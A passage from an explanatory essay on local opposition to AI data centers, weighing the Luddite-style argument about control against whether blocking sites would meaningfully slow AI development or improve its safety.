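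The political problem is harder to solve. If the movement defends data centers, it may lose the voters it needs for housing. If it helps to block them, it admits that neighbors sometimes have good reasons to say no, and homeowners will say the same about apartment buildings. The movement could try to separate the two issues by supporting firm limits on noise and pollution, requiring data centers to pay in full for their electricity, and letting anyone build who meets those conditions. That would satisfy many residents, but not people who fear how the computers will be used.

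### Control as the point

Some defenders of the opposition think the argument about costs misses what people care about. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) describes the original Luddites as skilled craftsmen who did not hate machines. They smashed weaving machines because a few business owners, backed by the state, were using the machines to take control of the craftsmen's livelihoods. On this view, who decides how to use AI and who gains from it matter more than whether it will make society richer.

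The Luddites had reason to worry about who would gain from the machines. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Critics of cultural pessimism can still say that stopping the machines would have been a terrible mistake, because wages later caught up, but a weaver who was thirty in 1812 might not have lived to see the benefit.

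Objections to the secrecy in Memphis also make more sense as complaints about control than about water or noise. If council members cannot find out what a company is doing nearby, residents have lost some say in how their city works, even if the air turns out to be clean. In one survey that Grist cites, only 7% of voters trusted the heads of technology companies to make decisions that affect their lives.

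However, a local veto over data centers is a poor way to get control over AI. A town that rejects a data center gains no say in what AI systems do, whom they replace at work or how carefully their developers test them. A local veto also gives power to whoever lives near the site, though most people AI will affect live elsewhere. Brookings itself proposes rules about how AI is used, such as limits on monitoring workers and on letting AI replace human decision-makers. These rules would apply wherever companies put their computers.

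### Whether blocking data centers makes AI safer

Blocking a data center could make AI safer by slowing its development. People who make the exception argument worry about how fast AI may improve itself, and AI research needs computers for experiments. With far fewer computers, developers would probably progress more slowly, and safety researchers would have more time.

Local opposition is unlikely to have that effect at its present scale. Suppose, for illustration, that AI computing capacity would otherwise double every year and that opponents keep it permanently 5% below that path. Developers would reach any given level of capacity about four weeks late (log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.074 years). If opponents kept capacity 20% below the path, the delay would be a little under four months. Delays this short would do little good unless researchers used them especially well.

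Even these figures hold only if nobody builds the missing data centers elsewhere. Companies are already moving into rural areas far from the older centers in Virginia and California, and the Trump administration wants to turn Cold War uranium plants into sites for data centers and power stations. New Yorkers can use a model that a company trained in Texas, so New York's ban doesn't protect them from it. Companies may also build some data centers abroad. In 2025 OpenAI announced a large data center project in the United Arab Emirates. If more sites are in countries with less oversight, AI could become harder to control, even if its development slows a little.

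An AI company short of computing power can also choose what to give up. If it expects its own research to bring the largest rewards, it might protect that research and charge the public more for chatbots. People would then lose ordinary benefits of AI while the work that most worries safety researchers continued.

A national or international limit would be much harder to avoid. It could target the specialized chips that Heninger describes or the largest training runs, and so slow dangerous research without blocking a hospital's computers. But it would resemble the licensing that Crawford opposes, so people who accept his critique would still have to decide whether AI is dangerous enough to justify such a limit.

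Local campaigns might help bring about such rules by making politicians pay attention. Anger about data centers could lead to broader limits on technology companies, according to Grist, which also describes how a similar movement stalled. In 2014 New York banned fracking, a method of extracting natural gas, after people from both parties had fought it over water, noise and pollution. Alex Beauchamp, who took part in that campaign and now works against data centers, expected other states to follow. Instead, the issue became partisan, and only five states ban fracking today. American gas production grew by more than 40% in the decade after New York's ban because drillers carried on elsewhere.
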